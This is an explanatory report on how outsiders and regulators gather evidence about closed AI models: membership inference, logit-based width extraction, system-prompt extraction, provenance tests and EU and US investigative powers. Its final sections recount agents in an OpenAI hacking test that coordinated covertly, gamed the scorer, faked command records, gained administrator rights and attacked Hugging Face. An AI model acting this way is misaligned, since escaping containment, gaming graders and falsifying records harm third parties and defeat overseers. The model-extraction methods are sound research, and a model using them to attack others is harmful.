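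Getting a score can be difficult with closed models because the usual methods need the probability of each token. Ahmed and colleagues could not get those probabilities from any of the four companies' programming interfaces. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes a test for whole datasets that uses only a model's output text. In experiments on openly available models, the test wrongly flagged few of the datasets that had not been in the training data. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which datasets had been used, which outsiders testing a closed model do not know.

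### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish the false positive rate of a test for whether a closed model was trained on a particular text. To measure it properly, a researcher would have to train the same model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the training method, and training the model even once would be too expensive. They have to use substitutes for this measurement, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each.

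One substitute is to compare the disputed article with articles published after the model's training cutoff. But newer articles mention new people and events, so they are harder for the model to predict. An older article could therefore score higher even if the model was never trained on it. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference, but the developer may have collected that publisher's work years earlier, and then the articles from just before the cutoff would not be in the data either. Developers also sometimes add data from after the official cutoff.

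An author could instead test a model on a published book and its unpublished drafts. But drafts usually differ in quality from the published text, and publication itself changes what else is on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on the novels would still score "Harry Potter" as more familiar, because it would have been trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about him. The test would wrongly count that familiarity as evidence of training on the book.

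In an earlier paper, *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu found a similar weakness. The tests often flagged records that closely resembled training examples, as well as the examples themselves. Rezaei and Liu imagined an auditor who tells a jury that a company misused sensitive data. The company could attack the auditor's credibility by showing how often the test flagged similar records that the company had never used.

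The error rate can decide whether a positive result is worth anything. Suppose a test detects 20% of the texts that were in the training data, and that 10% of the texts under suspicion were really there. Out of 1,000 texts, 100 were in the data and the test flags 20 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the other 900. The probability that a flagged text was in the data is then

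20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%.

If the actual false positive rate is 5%, the test wrongly flags 45 texts, and the probability that a flag is right falls to 20 / (20 + 45), or about 31%. With these figures, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the false positive rate is below about 2.2%, so a claimant would need to know the rate quite precisely.

### What newer experiments found

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the missing comparison on a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI had published the data, settings and training order for a late stage of the model's training. The researchers matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated that stage with the chosen documents in place of some of the original data. The institute's own model served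 as the version that had not been trained on them.

Even with this nearly ideal comparison, the test rarely detected that an individual document was in the training data. It flagged 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, 79% of flags would be correct if half the suspected documents were in the data, but only 17% would be correct if 5% were. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing.

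Some documents were easier to identify. When the researchers set a separate threshold for posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the test caught 52% of them. It also did better on repeated documents, catching about 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Widely copied texts should therefore be the easiest to detect, but their source is also the hardest to establish.

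The experiment also found that training on scientific papers made similar papers easier for the model to predict, even though the researchers had deliberately left those out. This effect was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. Anyone who compared the two models without using matched papers could mistake general familiarity with a subject for proof of copying.

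Testing a whole collection at once, known as dataset inference, can work much better because it combines many small signals. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% false positive rate. That estimate used a near-identical comparison model. The number of pairs hardly changed with a comparison model trained on the same data in a different order, but it rose to 87 with an earlier version of the model. A news publisher has thousands of articles, which is easily enough text, but it would still need matching articles that the developer had not used and a suitable comparison model.

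The main difficulty is finding comparison texts that match the suspected training data. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that ordinary differences in topic between blog posts caused many false positives. It proposes using a model to write the comparison texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this approach on small datasets and got the right answer in 12 of 32 cases. The test mostly detected the difference between real and synthetic writing, and it missed nearly all the data the models had trained on. With far more text, that difference largely disappeared in at least one collection.

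A developer could also make detection harder by rewording documents before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine membership tests became much less accurate at detecting the original documents when models were trained on versions with the same meaning but different wording. This is a reason to distrust a negative result, since the model may have learned from a reworded version, but it does not make a positive result more likely to be wrong.

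These experiments answer part of the objection from Zhang and colleagues. A sound test is possible when researchers have the training recipe, a close comparison model and properly matched texts. For a closed model, usually only the developer has the recipe and the comparison model. A court could ask the developer to run the test or give an expert the materials, but by then the claimant might find it simpler to search the training data.

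### Evidence planted in advance

A publisher can avoid having to find comparison texts by planting something random in its work before a developer collects it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a US case about telephone directories, four of the fictitious entries Rural had put in its listings appeared in Feist's directory. This was good evidence of copying, but Rural still lost because copyright did not protect its alphabetical list of names and numbers.

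For a language model, the planted item can be a meaningless string of characters that readers never see. Suppose a publisher picks one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. After the developer releases a model, the publisher asks how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 strings. If the model never saw the planted string, it has no reason to prefer it, so the string is equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues show that if there are *N* strings, and the publisher counts any place in the top *k* as a positive result, then

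false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*.

The planted string therefore has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten by accident. The publisher doesn't need to know what else was in the training data or how the developer trained the model. But it must choose the string at random and make sure the choice has not influenced anything else the model might have been trained on. A memorable phrase would be a bad choice because people might quote it.

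The publisher must choose the string and plant it before the developer collects its data. A string chosen afterwards proves nothing, because the publisher could pick whichever one the model happened to rank highest. Lodging the list and the chosen string with an independent person at the start would help. If the publisher checks many strings or many models, it must also account for the greater chance that one check will succeed by accident.

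A watermark spreads the random signal through ordinary prose. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then chooses slightly more green ones when it writes or edits the text. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. The publisher can count the green words in the model's output and calculate the probability of getting so many by chance. Zhang and colleagues say this can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. A single publisher's work would usually be a much smaller share of a large model's data.

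A trap page is a web page that ordinary readers have no reason to visit. The publisher can show each automated visitor a different random string and record who received which. If a model later favours the string sent to a particular crawler, that is evidence linking the crawler's visit to the training data. The visit alone would not prove training, because the developer might have discarded the page or fetched it for a search feature.

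Planted evidence has a low and calculable false positive rate, but it can easily miss real training. Developers often remove hidden text and repeated passages, and a string that appears only once may have little effect on a model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, its planted signals were 73 times as likely to trigger a positive result when the text had been in the training data as when it had not. If there were a 10% chance beforehand that the model had trained on the text, a positive result would raise it to about 89%. The 73-fold figure comes from simulations rather than from models actually trained on planted text, so it is only a guide to what a publisher could achieve.

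Publishers can still add traps to new work, but this won't help with the books and articles that developers have already collected. For those, a claimant who can't extract a long passage will usually need the company's own records.

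## Can outsiders infer a model's size, hidden instructions or ancestry?

Outsiders have used the outputs of closed models to identify training texts, and also to work out a model's size, the hidden instructions its developer gave it and whether it descends from another company's model.

### How output scores reveal a model's width

Before it writes each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's width. The model's last layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Outsiders can work out the width from these outputs because the vocabulary is much larger than the width. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the width is usually a few thousand.

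A toy model might have a width of two, meaning it has two hidden numbers, and a vocabulary of five words. Its last layer holds two fixed weights for each word: cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1), sun (1, 1), rain (2, −1) and tea (1, −1). To score a word, the model multiplies the first weight by the first hidden number and the second weight by the second, then adds the results.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | cat | dog | sun | rain | tea |
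|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that row C is exactly twice row A minus row B. Every other prompt will also produce a mixture of A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all five scores. The width is therefore the smallest number of rows that can be mixed to produce all the others. In a real model, rounding makes these relationships slightly inexact, so researchers look for the point at which extra rows add only rounding error.

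Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to OpenAI's models. The company's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but users could add a bias to any token's score to push it into the top five. If *R* is the token the model already favoured and *i* is a token that receives a bias of *B*, then

score(*R*) − score(*i*) = log *p*(*R*) − log *p*(*i*) + *B*.

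The researchers repeated this for other tokens to recover the full set of relative scores. They spent $1 on queries to find that ada, an older model, had a width of 1,024, and $2 to find that babbage, another older model, had a width of 2,048. They also found the widths of a third older model and two versions of GPT-3.5, but withheld the GPT-3.5 figures at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

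A court could have relied on this method without OpenAI's confirmation, because anyone can check it on open-weight models. Carlini and colleagues tried it on six and got within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model does not use all its dimensions. However, a developer who expects the test can defeat it. The same researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding random noise to its last layer. Width is also only a rough guide to a model's parameter count, the total number of its weights.

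### What still works

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. By October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025).

The method in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the log-probability of each token the model writes. The researchers send strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that make the model's next token hard to predict. After enough repetitions, the same tokens have appeared in reply to many different prompts, so the researchers can build a table of scores like the one above. To estimate the number of layers, they measure how long the model takes to process long prompts.

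In tests on 32 open-weight models, width estimates were off by 23% on average. Given the correct width, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters. These errors are too large to support a court finding about a closed model's exact design. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers knew what hardware it was running on. A typical width estimate took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

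Other researchers estimate size from how much text a model has memorized. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts. Larger models tend to get more words right, so comparing a closed model's score with those of open-weight models of known size gives an estimate of its minimum size. Nikolić tested the method on 16 open-weight models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many large models do. Every minimum was correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

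Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead used obscure factual questions and calibrated the scores on 93 open-weight models. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. This is compatible with Nikolić's minimum of 111 billion for the same model, but the true figure remains very uncertain.

Refusals also make a model look smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. A judge could use estimates like these to question a company's stated size if it was wrong by a factor of ten or more, but not to settle a dispute over a factor of two.

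### Getting a model to repeat hidden text

Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or another business places before the user's first message. Users can often get the model to repeat these instructions, because they are part of the text it responds to. But models also invent instructions when asked for them. Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, so testers can check extracted text against them. When a prompt is unpublished, testers have to judge from the model's outputs alone.

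Richard Weiss, a user who often extracts system prompts, prompted Claude Opus 4.5 on the day Anthropic released it in late 2025. The model's reply included a section called "soul_overview", and Weiss got it to produce about 14,000 tokens describing how Claude should think and behave. He first suspected that the model had invented the text, because earlier Claude models had made up parts of their system messages. But when he regenerated the response ten times, he found only one difference, a dropped parenthesis, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that other users obtained identical passages.

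This consistency was the best evidence that the text was real. A model that chooses words with ordinary randomness will produce a different version of an invented document each time. To have even a 50% chance of repeating 14,000 tokens exactly, it would have to give each token a probability of about 99.995% on average. However, if a tester turns the randomness down so that the model always picks the most likely next token, it will repeat an invented document just as exactly. Anyone presenting such evidence should therefore record the randomness setting.

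A tester could also use the same kind of prompt to ask for a document that certainly does not exist. If the model produces text for it just as consistently, the repetition proves little. Another check is to start from different points in the text, because a model that has memorised a document should continue it correctly from the middle as well as the beginning.

Even if a model produces exactly the same text every time, this shows only that it has memorised the text, not who wrote it or why it was in the training data. For this reason, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, held off reporting the discovery until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed it on 2 December. She said the output was "based on a real document" that Anthropic had trained Claude on, and that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate".

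Anthropic published a full version in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it was more than 35,000 tokens long, over twice the length of the text Weiss had extracted. Askell had said that the company was still revising the document, so a passage that appears in only one version could be Claude's mistake or Anthropic's edit, and only the company's dated drafts could show which. Without confirmation, a court should not rely on the exact wording of an extracted document. But the extraction would give a claimant a good reason to request the original in discovery, and a name to identify it by.

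### When one model descends from another

Developers often build a new model by continuing to train an existing one. Investigators who have the weights of both models can test for this. Consistently renumbering a network's internal units doesn't change its outputs, so their order is arbitrary. If two models started training from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. The investigators can shuffle the units of one model 99 times and compare each version with the other model. If the original order matches better than all 99 shuffles, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 100.

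*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used tests of this kind on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests work regardless of what data the models trained on, but they can fail if someone deliberately disguises the copying. A court's expert with both sets of weights could run them without relying on the developer's claims, though getting the weights of a closed model would be the obstacle.

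Two disputes in South Korea show how easily people can misread a simpler comparison. Both concerned models entered in a government competition that required teams to train them from scratch. On 1 January 2026 the head of another start-up accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found 96.8% similarity between the two models in parts of a component called LayerNorm, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

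Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the claim false and the similarity a statistical illusion. The next day he showed training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 industry and government officials, Digital Today reports. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

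LayerNorm weights usually start training at the same value and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two lists of numbers are, is 100% when the lists are in exactly the same proportions. Two unrelated lists whose values average 1 and typically vary by 0.18 would have a cosine similarity of about 97%.

The second dispute concerned Naver Cloud. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that outside developers found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the image-processing component of Naver's model and the corresponding component of an Alibaba model, and that Naver admitted using Alibaba's component. On 15 January the science ministry eliminated Naver for failing the originality requirement. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times,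 2026) reports that Naver accepted the decision. The similarity scores in the two disputes were less than three percentage points apart, but only the accusation against Naver proved correct. A high score is therefore weak evidence of copying unless someone has also measured how similar the same component is in unrelated models.

Tests that use only outputs need the same kind of baseline. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to a suspected descendant, its alleged parent and a set of unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 62% of prompts, that points to ancestry if its agreement with the closest control is 54%, but not if it is 61%. The result depends on the controls, so a developer could object that the alleged parent's training data was more similar to its own model's than any control's was.

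Shared mistakes are stronger evidence that two models are related. Li compares how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts. Independent models may both have learned the correct answer, but they should rarely make up the same wrong one. Even so, both could have learned an error from the same web page, or one could have been trained on the other's replies without using its weights.

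An accuser with good training records can run a stronger test. Developers usually train on documents in a random order, and a model tends to remember the later ones slightly better. If a rival's model also predicts those later documents better, it is probably not independent, because its makers had no other way to know the order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into a test with an exact false positive rate, which is possible because the order is random, like the choice of a planted string. A court could rely on the test without the accused company's cooperation if enough of the model's output were available. But the accuser would have to reveal part of its training order to let others check the result, and the tests are costly to run.

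A simple clue can be enough to make a company disclose a model's ancestry. In March 2026, users noticed references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, in Composer 2, a new coding model from the software company Cursor. The references alone didn't prove that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, since they could have come from Kimi's replies in the training data. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), but said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. Dataconomy reports that Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, and that a Cursor co-founder called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

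### Accusations of training on a rival's outputs

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its replies. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and others object when competitors distill their models without permission.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The announcement includes no response from any of the three, and it summarises Anthropic's records without reproducing them, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the allegation.

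Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to each request and information from other firms that had seen the same activity, rather than from similar outputs. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of who used Claude and what those users asked. They could support a claim that the companies broke Anthropic's terms of service even if they never trained a model on the replies.

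The records are weaker evidence of what happened to the replies afterwards. Anthropic infers that the companies trained on the replies because the prompts were so numerous and repetitive, and some asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. An accused company might answer that it was comparing Claude with its own products, which would be more plausible for 150,000 exchanges than for 13 million. It might also blame a reseller. Anthropic describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so a court would want to know how Anthropic separated the two.

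If a rival's model reproduced Claude's unusual mistakes, that would suggest its training data contained text from Claude. It would not show who collected the text or whether they used fraudulent accounts, because people post chatbot replies all over the web. To prove the whole accusation, Anthropic would need both its own account records and evidence from the rival's training data. With only the account records, a court could find that the rival collected the replies but would have to infer that it trained on them.

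Testimony can help establish a model's ancestry. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, was asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He replied that AI companies generally do this, and when OpenAI's lawyer took that as a yes, he said "Partly". His answer is more direct evidence than any similarity score, but it doesn't establish which models xAI used or how much.

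### Is this the model that caused the dispute?

These tests are useful only if the tester has the right model. Even when the developer has not changed the model behind a product's name, a reseller may substitute a cheaper one, and an honest provider may store the weights at lower precision to save money.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two interfaces serve the same model. The tester sends both interfaces the same 25 or so prompts, collects about ten replies to each, and counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If the interfaces serve the same model, replies from different interfaces should match about as often as replies from the same one. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and remeasure the gap. With a 5% false positive rate,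 the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as less precise weights or added watermarks.

The researchers applied the test to 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged eleven as giving replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had matched the published weights, the test would have flagged one or two by chance, so most of the eleven probably did differ. The test did not show what had caused the differences or whether anyone had been dishonest.

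*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found similar problems with closed models sold by unofficial resellers. On mathematics and science questions, one seller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's. The paper cautions that a seller could pass this test and still be dishonest, because the test covers only the prompts the researchers tried. Some simpler checks compare how many tokens each service reports for the same text, but *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that a dishonest reseller could rewrite the number.

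A court could rely on the test by Gao and colleagues to find that two interfaces behaved differently, if both sides could repeat it. But to show that an interface serves the genuine model, the tester needs trustworthy replies from that model. Anyone can generate these for Llama from the published weights, but for a closed model they have to come from the developer's own service, so the evidence still depends partly on the developer's word. A chatbot and the programming interface may also behave differently because of a system prompt or filter, even if the weights are identical.

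Someone who complains about a single harmful reply usually has only one conversation, far too little for this test. If they act quickly, they or their lawyer can send the same service a few hundred standard prompts and save the replies with the dates and settings. An expert can repeat the prompts months later to check whether the service has changed.

Outsiders cannot run such checks on a model that its developer has retired. OpenAI has withdrawn ada and babbage, for example, so nobody outside the company can repeat the width measurements on them. If a developer restores a retired model for a court, the claimant could check that it is the right version by comparing its replies with saved ones. If they didn't match, the court would still have to find out whether it was the wrong version or the right one running with different software or settings.

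## What can regulators and invited evaluators obtain?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a closed model's weights without a lawsuit, which no public court order has yet forced a developer to give. US agencies can demand documents and sworn answers before they accuse a company of wrongdoing. Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators into their offices on negotiated terms.

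### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers of these models to keep, and any other information it needs to check that they comply. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* also describes a "structured dialogue" that the Commission's AI Office can hold with the company before sending a formal request.

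A developer can be fined for not answering a request from the European Commission, or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company therefore risks a fine if it exaggerates its safety testing in such an answer. It would not risk this fine by making the same claim in a blog post, which would not count as an answer to a request.

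Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself if the company's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, without first finding the documents inadequate.

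Article 92 does not mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for applying it, allows access to them. Access may also cover the computers that host the model, the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about ordinary replies might not justify a demand for weights.

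The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, which helps to keep the test questions secret.

When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the person has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Like the expert rules in US protective orders, this requirement could count against many of the people who know these models best.

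Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or breaking the Act's other rules, but it must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

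Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full file, under confidentiality terms much like those of a US protective order. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding.

The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 are better suited to finding out how a model behaves than what its makers knew. They do not include surprise inspections or questioning staff under oath, so the Commission would have to rely mainly on documents the company supplied to establish what a manager knew or intended.

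### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

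Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, according to The Next Web. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that an agent attacking another company's servers is plainly operating in those conditions. The developers could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the agents to get out.

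OpenAI could also argue that a fine would be retroactive, because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. The Commission could reply that the duties themselves had applied since August 2025. The timing argument would not protect a company that gave the Commission a misleading answer in the autumn.

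### What US authorities can demand

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to assure itself that it is not. Regulators therefore avoid a problem that private claimants can face, which is needing evidence of a violation before they can demand the records that would show it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

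The FTC normally keeps its demands for information confidential, but The Washington Post published one sent to OpenAI in 2023. It asked what data OpenAI had trained its models on, how the company dealt with false statements about real people, and what had happened in a security incident that March. Sam Altman said that OpenAI followed the law and would cooperate. The leaked document is good evidence of what the FTC wanted to know, but it contains none of OpenAI's answers.

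Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to supply information for a study without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement, and what they tell users and parents. The answers would be useful evidence about safety claims, but the FTC usually publishes only a report that combines the companies' information. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish the staff report until September 2024.

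State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer-protection laws. In August 2025 Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI, which it suspected of misleadingly presenting chatbots as mental-health tools. Both companies pointed to disclaimers telling users they were not talking to a real person or a professional. California's attorney general has both subpoenaed and sued OpenAI. If an attorney general files a case, some of the evidence may become public in court papers, but an investigation that ends without one may leave no public record of what the company handed over.

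The federal government also gets early access to some models, and little about that arrangement is public. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice, after the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore have no official account of the tests to compare with a developer's statement that the government tested its model.

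### What Italy's regulator found about ChatGPT

A regulator may be able to reach findings about a closed model's developer without examining the model. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, after a bug exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. The Garante stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, then let the service return after OpenAI made changes.

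In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had not properly explained this use of data to the public. It also found that OpenAI had failed to notify the regulator of the March breach and had no adequate way to keep out children under 13.

The Garante relied largely on OpenAI's own answers and documents, its privacy notices, and ChatGPT's sign-up process. European data protection law requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so the Garante could find a breach if OpenAI could not show that it had settled on a legal basis before launching ChatGPT. In a typical US civil suit, the plaintiff would have had the burden of proof.

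OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period, and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The Garante's findings therefore come from a decision that no longer has legal force and shouldn't be treated as established fact. But courts can annul a regulator's decision for procedural or legal reasons as well as factual ones, so the annulment alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had a legal basis for its training.

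### Six days inside OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

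The attack grew out of a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages in its cache.

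About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in, but believed that the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, summarising OpenAI's first account, had instead described the attack as a break-in to steal the solutions.

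METR based its conclusion about motive on the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI supplied without redactions. Such reasoning does not always fully explain why a model acts as it does. It is still far better evidence than a tester could get through a public interface, because the attack depended on hundreds of agents and a shared system that no outsider could recreate.

The choice of records strongly affected what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these they could learn how the attack happened, but not what share of the agents took part. After the investigators pointed out this kind of limitation, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, including some they already had. With the fuller data,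 they could estimate that more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack.

They also checked for missing records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that gaps in individual transcripts left them with only a little over 90% of it. This is a good check, but 100 messages is a small sample. If the dataset had included the agents behind only 97% of the board's messages, a sample of that size would still have had a transcript for every message about 5% of the time.

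The agents may have altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

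Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts that people could check by other means are therefore more reliable than the anecdotes about what particular agents intended.

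The remaining roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This could help OpenAI argue that the EU's research exemption applies. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product, so the Commission would want to know whether OpenAI had already put it on the European market when the attack began.

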